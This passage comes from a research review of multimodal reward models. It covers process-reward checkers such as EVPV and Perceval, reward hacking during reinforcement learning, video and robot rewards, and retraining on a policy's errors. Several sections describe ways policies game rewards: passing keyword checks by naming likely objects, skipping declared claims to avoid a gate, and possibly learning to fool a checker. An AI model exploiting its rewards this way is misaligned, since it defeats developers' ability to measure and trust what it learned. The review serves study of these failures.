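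The gate moves both positive and negative rewards towards zero. If the base model had correctly given a bad step −0.8, an unsupported claim would raise its reward to −0.006. EVPV therefore withholds credit for a false visual claim but does not penalise it, and it can reduce the penalty on a step that the base model had already scored as wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on VisualProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people marked each step as correct or incorrect. They report macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect steps. Their 7-billion-parameter model with EVPV scored 67.5%, against 62.0% for VisualPRM-8B, the earlier process reward model that also appeared in the image-editing audit. Adding EVPV to six general vision-language models raised all their scores, by between 0.7 points for GPT-4o mini and 6.9 points for Qwen3-VL-235B.

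The gate probably isn't responsible for those six gains. A general model in this test gives each step a reward of either 1 or −1, and the evaluation counts a positive reward as "correct". Multiplying the reward by a positive gate can't change its sign. But Wang and colleagues also included the extracted facts in the prompt for these models, which could change the rewards. Their own model's result varies slightly with the gate's threshold, between 66.7% and 67.5%, which shouldn't happen under the scoring rule they describe, so it is unclear exactly how they applied the gate in this test.

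The gate can affect selection, which depends on the size of each reward. Wang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per question from three sizes of InternVL2.5 and kept the one with the best score. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Policy | No selection | Selection by VisualPRM | Selection by the EVPV model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 32.8 | 41.4 | 41.7 |
| 26 billion | 37.2 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
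| 38 billion | 45.4 | 50.7 | 55.2 |

Selection with EVPV helped at every policy size, but its advantage over VisualPRM was substantial only for the largest policy. With the two smaller policies, VisualPRM scored 6 to 7 points higher on the vision-only version of MathVerse, which puts the question inside the image. One would expect explicit visual checking to help most on such problems.

To test whether the extracted facts matter, Wang and colleagues corrupted a growing share of them and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy fell steadily for every model they tested. This is good causal evidence that the verdicts depend on the facts, and a stronger kind of evidence than a benchmark gain. Several related tests on their own model agree with it:

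| Change | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| none | 67.5 |
| ordinary caption instead of structured facts | 63.4 |
| no facts | 62.1 |
| facts with their relations scrambled | 59.8 |
| facts but no image | 54.9 |
| neither facts nor image | 48.2 |

The model scored lower with scrambled facts than with no facts, so it was not benefiting merely from a longer prompt. It also needed the image, since its score was 12.5 points lower with the facts alone. Dropping facts from the list lowered the score to 35.8%, far below the score with no facts at all, which is hard to reconcile with the other results.

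Errors in the extractor limit the system. In a human check of 534 problems, 82% of the extracted facts were correct, and the extractor had found 92% of the facts needed for a solution. Facts about relations were the least accurate, at 74%. The policy can also leave claims off its checklist. In an audit of 1,780 steps, it omitted the claim for 5.9% of the steps that needed the image. The rate was 10.6% for the smallest policy and 1.2% for the largest. Wang and colleagues see little incentive for the policy to cheat, because a separate model supplies the base reward. But a step with no declared claim avoids the gate, so a policy trained on these scores could raise its reward by declaring fewer claims. None of the audited policies had been trained on these scores.

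The matching program brings back some sensitivity to wording. It treats two names as the same object only if they share at least half of their combined words. If the extractor lists the "cylinder base radius" and the policy writes "radius of the round base", the names share only two of six words. The claim gets no support, however accurate it is, and the gate nearly closes. The program is more lenient with numbers. It accepts those within 15%, so a claim of seven objects passes when the extractor counted eight.

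EVPV as built would not help with the fence example. Its list of facts has no category for colour, so the program would probably treat "the fence is red" as a claim it can't interpret. The claim's support and the gate would then both be 0.5, whatever the colour of the fence.

### Finding the false words

*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Perceval, a more flexible checker that needs neither a checklist from the policy nor a fixed set of categories. Perceval takes the image, question and response, compares each visual claim with the image, and quotes the exact passages that are wrong. It learned this from examples that Gemini 2.5 Pro annotated. In principle, it could flag the word "blue" in a description of the red fence.

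Min and colleagues use these quotations during reinforcement learning. GRPO normally gives every token in a response the same advantage, which is positive for above-average responses. Their version lowers the advantage of the tokens that Perceval flags:

token advantage = A − 0.1 × |A|

Flagged tokens get 0.9 when A is 1 and −1.1 when A is −1. The main reward still depends on whether the final answer is correct, so Perceval adjusts which words receive the credit or blame but does not determine which response wins. Unlike EVPV, it penalizes false claims even when the response did badly overall.

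The improvements over ordinary GRPO were modest. On V*, a test of finding small objects in large photographs, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 83.3% for a 3-billion-parameter policy and from 84.3% to 86.4% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The test has only 191 questions, so the policies answered about six and four more questions correctly, respectively. Scores on most other benchmarks improved too, including some on mathematics, where Min and colleagues had not applied the penalty. The larger policy got slightly worse at reading charts.

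Raising the penalty factor from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the smaller policy's score on V* to 78.5%, below its score with no penalty. Min and colleagues think this happens because Perceval flags whole passages, so training also penalizes the harmless words within them.

They also argue that the policy did not learn to fool Perceval, because the share of flagged responses fell at first and then levelled off. That isn't strong evidence, because a policy could keep making the errors Perceval catches at a steady rate while making more of the errors it misses. A separate checker, or people inspecting a sample of unflagged responses, would test this better.

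Perceval can also correct responses after training. Min and colleagues cut a response just before its first false claim and had the policy continue from there, repeating this as needed. With up to 16 attempts, the smaller policy reached 89.5% on V*, compared with 85.9% for the most common answer among 16 responses.

The simplest way to add explicit checking is to ask for it in the prompt. Lee and colleagues tried prompts that require a judge to inspect each input before giving a score. This needs no training and works with any judge that follows instructions, but not with a scalar reward model, which writes no text. It also relies on the same model whose use of the image is in doubt, with no separate extractor to check that model's output against.

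Lee and colleagues' results for extended reasoning suggest where such inspection might help. The table shows BD, the measure of falling scores described earlier, for the four judges they tested both with and without extended reasoning.

| Judge | Black image, without → with reasoning | Unrelated image, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.113 → 0.391 | 0.585 → 0.634 |
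| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.539 → 0.680 | 0.973 → 0.959 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.445 → 0.556 | 0.862 → 0.905 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.278 → 0.291 | 0.818 → 0.809 |

Reasoning made all four judges more responsive to a missing picture, though only slightly for Haiku. It made little difference when the picture was unrelated, partly because the Claude models already did well on that test. Neither test requires a judge to notice errors in visual details, such as the colour of a fence.

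## When inputs change during training and use

Li, Wen and colleagues took the failure on edited answers as a sign that multimodal reward models can't adapt to a changing world. "Adapt" could mean tolerate, generalise or update. A reward model is tolerant if its rankings stay the same under harmless variation, such as a rewording that keeps the meaning. It generalises if it ranks answers correctly on kinds of data it did not train on. It updates if its weights change as the data change.

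A reward model with fixed weights can be tolerant and generalise, but it cannot update. The stress test examined tolerance, but it used only one pair of answers, and the edits may not have been harmless. The fall in accuracy from 91.4% to 68.1% on unfamiliar datasets is much stronger evidence, though about generalisation. Neither experiment involved updating.

In practice, a reward model's inputs change even when the model stays the same. Developers use it to score answers from newer policies, reinforcement learning changes how a policy writes, and robots encounter new rooms and objects. If the model doesn't generalise to these changes, its developers have to retrain it.

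### Selecting among a new policy's answers

Best-of-N selection is a practical test of generalisation. Li, Wen and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 InternVL2-8B answers to each question. GPT-4o then graded the selected answers on MM-Vet, LLaVA-Bench and MMHal-V, a version of the MMHalBench hallucination test in which the grader also sees the image. Higher scores are better on all three.

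| Training data | Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback | shortcut-aware | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID | standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID | shortcut-aware | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V | standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V | shortcut-aware | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

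In three of the nine standard cases, selection produced worse answers than no selection. The POVID model lowered the LLaVA-Bench score from 73.3 to 69.6, and the RLHF-V model lowered the MM-Vet score from 43.4 to 39.9. The RLHF-V model also lowered the LLaVA-Bench score, but only by 0.2 points, which is too small a difference to matter.

Shortcut-aware training, which gives more weight to pairs that a text-only model gets wrong, improved all nine results. It raised the POVID model's LLaVA-Bench score to 73.8 and the RLHF-V model's MM-Vet score to 44.5. These are only 0.5 and 1.1 points above the scores without selection, so in these two cases the method mostly removed the harm. Every reward model improved the hallucination score, probably because all three datasets reward accuracy about the image.

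Li, Wen and colleagues found that the shortcut-aware models also held up better as the number of candidates grew. With more candidates, an overrated answer is more likely to be selected.

The benefit of selecting answers with a reward model also depends on the policy that generates them. Li, Fan and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 500 hard questions about photographs. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the most common answer was correct 66.8% of the time, while the answer chosen by their 2-billion-parameter reward model was correct 77.6% of the time. With a 2-billion-parameter policy, the figures were 73.6% and 74.2%. Selection helped more with the larger policy because that policy often repeated the same wrong answer, which made its most common answer unreliable.

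Training the reward model on preferences may not have been necessary for that gain. With the larger policy, a vision-language model without that training reached 76.0% by choosing the answer to which it assigned the highest probability, and the difference between 76.0% and 77.6% is within the margin of error.

### How reinforcement learning changes the answers

In reinforcement learning, a reward model's scores affect the answers it has to score next, because each new batch contains more of whatever scored highly before. Some of those features make the answers better, but others scored highly only because the reward model made a mistake. The answers can gradually become unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

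The usual objective, average reward minus β times the distance from the starting policy, has a known solution:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose 1% of the starting policy's answers contain a phrase that the reward model overrates by two points, and all the answers would otherwise score the same. If β is 0.5, the multiplier for answers with the phrase is exp(4), or about 55. Training to the optimum would raise their share from 1% to 36%. If β is 0.25, their share would reach 97%.

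A test on the starting policy's answers would hardly reveal the problem. Only about 2% of random pairs have the phrase in just one answer, so ranking all of those pairs wrongly would lower accuracy by at most about two points.

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, tracked a trained reward model during a run of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on reasoning problems with images, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Three of the four runs added a second reward for the reasoning. In one, it came from a process reward model that marked each step true or false. In another, it came from a judge that scored each solution separately, and in the third, from a judge that ranked the correct solutions to the same problem.

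The table gives averages over five benchmarks. An answer counts as reliable if it is correct and, according to a judge model, follows from the reasoning before it.

| Reward | Correct answers | Reliable answers |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| final answer only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| plus process reward model | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| plus separate scores from a judge | 53.8% | 52.3% |
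| plus ranking by a judge | 55.9% | 54.7% |

The process reward model helped early in training, but the benefit faded, and the policy finished about where it had started. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the policy's solutions becoming too different from the reward model's training data.

That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, such as by measuring the process reward model's accuracy on early and late solutions. In the run with no process reward model, the share of reliable answers also rose and then fell, peaking at about 51% between steps 20 and 30 and dropping to 47.4% by step 140. A rule that checks the final answer does not become less accurate as the policy changes, so something other than an outdated reward model must have caused that decline. The rule does not check the reasoning, and the share of solutions whose reasoning did not support their answer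 rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140.

Adding its score to the reward for correctness may also have hurt the process reward model, because a wrong answer whose steps all passed could earn as much as a correct answer whose steps all failed. But the judge that scored solutions separately had the same weakness and did much better, so this can't be the whole explanation. The ranking judge avoided the problem by moving reward only among correct solutions.

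Neither judge saw the image. The instructions for separate scoring told the judge not to penalise a claim just for relying on the image, as long as the claim was plausible and the text did not contradict it. The improvement is therefore in how well the reasoning supports the answer. A policy could invent a plausible measurement, attribute it to a diagram, and still get full credit.

### Reward hacking with rules and judges

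*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026) measured how often policies exploit flawed rewards. The study trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes, mainly on a safety task in which they should answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, compared each model's answers before and after reinforcement learning and identified reward hacking.

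The experiment used three main rewards. The simplest scored only the structure of the output and strongly favoured refusals. Another also checked the answer for keywords from a reference answer. The most elaborate added a keyword check for visual evidence and a penalty for hallucinations. The table gives the share of answers to clear-cut questions that the larger model classified as reward hacking.

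| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| output structure | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| plus reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| plus keyword check of visual evidence | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, and so did models whose reward included the reference answer, but neither change solved the problem. With the structure-only reward, the largest policy's answers were worse than before training in 54.9% of comparisons. Adding the reference answer cut this to 26.4% and made the average answer slightly better than before training. Ambiguous questions made hacking more common, raising the smallest model's rate from 42.6% to 48.1% with the structure-only reward.

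The paper also concludes that training created new failures. Its evidence is that hacking was more common among answers whose reward had increased than among all answers. This is suggestive, but the calculation doesn't show whether the policy was already making the same mistake before training. The fall in average answer quality under the structure-only reward is better evidence that training did harm.

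Adding the keyword check increased hacking by two to three points at every model size. A policy can pass the check by naming objects that are likely to be in the picture, even if it hasn't used the picture. If the check looks for "fence" and "red", the answer "the fence is red" earns the reward even when it is irrelevant to the question.

A semantic check, in which a vision-language model judged whether the image supported the answer, lowered hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. This check can reject a false statement that contains all the right words. However, it was tested on questions about charts, while the keyword check was tested on the safety task, so differences between their results could come from the task as well as the checker. The same model provided the semantic reward and detected hacking, so training would probably lower the measured hacking rate even if the answers did not improve.

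The training algorithm also affected hacking rates. In a stress test, the reward was +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for everything else. Hacking rates were 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers. Reward also rose more slowly with GRPO, so its lower hacking rates may partly reflect slower learning rather than greater robustness.

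These rewards are rules or prompted judges, not scalar reward models trained on preferences. Most of the evidence on how multimodal rewards fail during reinforcement learning also comes from rules or prompted judges, including the experiments on image and video use below. It shows what can happen when a policy optimises a flawed reward, but not how often a model like Li, Wen and colleagues' would fail this way. They tested their model for selection rather than reinforcement learning.

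### When a correct reward does not teach a policy to look

A reward can score every answer correctly and still fail to teach a policy to use the image. Ye and colleagues showed this with geometry problems that a policy could partly learn to solve from the text. A 3-billion-parameter policy trained without images improved 57% as much as one trained with them. Replacing the training images with text descriptions led to 72% as much improvement, and replacing them with grey rectangles led to 52%. All these policies were tested with the real images.

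Training with real images can weaken visual skills even as benchmark accuracy rises. In two longer runs of 400 steps, accuracy on the geometry benchmark rose from 17.5% to about 44% and 45%. On a separate test, the policy had to read the position of a named point in two versions of the same plot. Accuracy on those pairs rose slightly at first, then fell to about 41%, below the 45.5% measured before training.

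Ye and colleagues then trained policies on questions that require the image, such as ones about the lowest point in a plot. On plots with 20 points, more than any plot in training, a 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training on grey images barely improved accuracy, and adding captions that revealed the answers removed most of the gain.

The reward was a poor measure of progress. It passed 0.97 out of 1 by step 13, but accuracy on plots with 12 and 20 points kept improving until step 75. A developer who stopped training when the reward levelled off would have missed much of the improvement.

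Training on a mix of the new task and ordinary problems improved accuracy on the new task with little loss on ordinary problems. Accuracy at finding points rose by 27.5 percentage points when a third of the training data came from the plots, and by 33 when all of the data did. The mixture left accuracy on ordinary problems at 51.9%, about the same as before training, while training only on plots lowered it to 41.9%.

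Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, found a related problem with video. Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer multiple-choice questions, mainly rewarding correct answers, and regularly shuffled the video frames to see whether the answers changed. At first, about 75% to 78% of answers stayed the same. The share rose to about 91% between roughly training steps 16 and 24. A second run with a different random seed gave nearly the same results over training.

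Xu then subtracted a penalty, λ, whenever an answer was correct but stayed the same after shuffling. The table gives averages from late in training.

| Penalty λ | Answers unchanged by shuffling | Correct answers | Correct and unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 78% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 47% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 38% |

Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives the share of answers that were correct but changed when the frames were shuffled. This share rose from 4% to 17%, so the penalty probably made the policy use frame order more. But total accuracy fell by 27 points. Xu attributes most of this drop to the loss of accuracy that came from shortcuts.

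The reward formula suggests a less favourable explanation. In the right format, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one earned 0.1. But a correct answer that did not change after shuffling earned 0 with λ at 1 and −1 with λ at 2, both less than a wrong answer earned. The reward therefore favoured wrong answers on some questions, particularly those the policy could answer from a single frame.

Shuffling the frames tests whether the policy is sensitive to their order, and some questions may not depend on order. If the answer doesn't change, the policy may still have used the video, since shuffling leaves every frame intact.

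Xu applied a penalty of 1 for 50 steps, starting from different points in the original run. Starting before the sharp rise brought the share of unchanged answers down to 60%, while starting after it left the share between 78% and 88%. The penalty evidently worked better when it started before the rise, at least for this one model and within 50 steps. In a longer run with the same penalty from the start, the share rose to 89% and later fell to 67%, so the increase was not permanent.

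### Rewards for real robots

Robots offer a more literal test of a changing environment. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained vision-language models to watch a video of a robot, read its instruction and rate its progress from 1 to 5. The larger model, RoboReward 8B, then supplied the rewards for training a real robot arm to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel and to open a drawer. Neither task was in the model's training data.

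The table gives success rates over 20 attempts at each task. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google model designed for reasoning about robots.

| Source of rewards | Toy monkey | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| before reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward produced large improvements on both tasks, though a person's rewards worked better. With 20 attempts, the difference between 80% and 90% is only two successes, and even the gap between 50% and 75% could be chance. The improvement over the starting policy is too large to be chance.

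The reward model's weights stayed fixed, so its success came from generalisation rather than updating. This is encouraging evidence against the broad claim that reward models with visual input can't work in real environments. But two short tasks are a small sample, and the experiment did not systematically vary lighting, camera position or the wording of the instruction.

The training data that Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues made may help explain the result. Most public robot videos show successes, so the researchers created failures by changing the instructions paired with videos. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a partial failure when they changed the instruction to putting the pepper on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short while keeping the original instruction.

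The two methods guard against different shortcuts. Changing the instruction makes it harder to get the right score from the video alone. However, a language model wrote the changed instructions, so the reward model could learn to recognize them by their wording, as might happen with GPT-4V's phrasing in POVID. Cutting the video short keeps the instruction the same, so only the video shows that the robot has not finished.

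Both methods improved generalisation. With both, the smaller RoboReward model had an average error of 0.845 points on the five-point scale across many kinds of robots. The error rose to 1.075 without the shortened videos and to 1.450 without either method. On a test set from RoboArena, a collection of real successes and failures that was always part of the training data, the error was about 0.8 in all three cases. As with Li, Wen and colleagues' datasets, good results on familiar data were weak evidence of good performance elsewhere.

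RoboReward 8B still generalised unevenly, with an average error of 0.665 overall but 1.394 on videos of a two-armed robot. A developer would need to test the reward model on their own robot and setting before relying on it.

In simulation, more accurate reward models produced better robot policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Li, Fan and colleagues found no such relation between benchmark accuracy and selection. The findings are compatible because the robot study measured accuracy on the same simulated tasks it used to train the policies. The errors in a general benchmark may be very different from those a particular policy makes.

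### Retraining on the policy's own errors

Li, Fan and colleagues tried updating the reward model itself. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt from the policies, labeled them with automatic checks, and paired correct answers with wrong ones. This gave them 3,462 pairs from two sets of captioning prompts and two question-answering benchmarks. They used these pairs to retrain the small linear head that produces the reward.

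CHAIR checks captions by comparing the objects they mention with the objects that people have labelled in the photograph. The version used here is the percentage of captions that mention at least one absent object, so lower is better. The table compares the policy's default captions with those each reward model chose from 16 candidates, averaged over two policies and two sets of prompts.

| Caption selected by | Captions with an absent object |
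|---|---|
| policy's default | 37.1% |
| earlier reward model, trained on edited captions | 39.7% |
| reward model retrained on the policy's errors | 32.1% |
| perfect selection using CHAIR | 7.7% |

Retraining reduced the rate by 5.1 percentage points compared with the default. Some training pairs came from the same captions used in this test, so a version trained without one set of prompts is a fairer check. On that set, the reduction was 4.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 6.9). The reward model had therefore learned something that carried over to new images, but its selections were still far from perfect.

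Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. On the benchmark's hallucination pairs, it fell from 76.9% to 68.8%, even though the captions it selected contained fewer hallucinations. In the detailed results, accuracy rose slightly on the reasoning part of MMRB2, from 53.3% to 53.9%, although the abstract says it fell on every reward benchmark.

The two kinds of test compare different answers. VL-RewardBench contains other models' answers, while the retrained model had learned to tell this policy's successes from its failures. Also, about 70% of the new pairs came from question answering, which may have weakened the model's other skills.

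The loss may be avoidable. With a 4-billion-parameter base model, continuing to train the existing head on 2,400 new pairs gave 69.0% on VL-RewardBench, slightly above its earlier 68.0%. Training a new head gave 61.6%. Li, Fan and colleagues do not report how well the 4-billion-parameter versions selected captions, so it is unclear whether the version that kept its old skills also gained the benefit of the update.

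Retraining the head takes little compute, but the whole process takes more. Sampling 16 answers to 2,000 prompts means generating 32,000 answers for each policy, then checking and scoring them. The method needs no new human preferences, but it relies on earlier human work. CHAIR needs photographs with labelled objects, and checking the other answers requires questions with known solutions, but most new images from users come with neither.

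Li, Fan and colleagues ran only one round, so they haven't shown whether repeated updates would keep pace with a changing policy. They also haven't shown that the update helps train a policy. When they trained a policy on automatically labeled pairs, the share of its captions that mentioned absent objects fell from 44.6% to 41.4%. Training on randomly ranked pairs lowered it slightly more, to 41.2%.

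The result also depends on CHAIR, which both supplied the caption labels and measured the improvement. Captions can score better by being vaguer or by making mistakes that CHAIR doesn't count. It checks only for a fixed list of objects, so it misses wrong colours. If the policy described a red fence as blue, CHAIR would not mark the caption as wrong, and retraining on its labels would not teach the reward model to catch the error.
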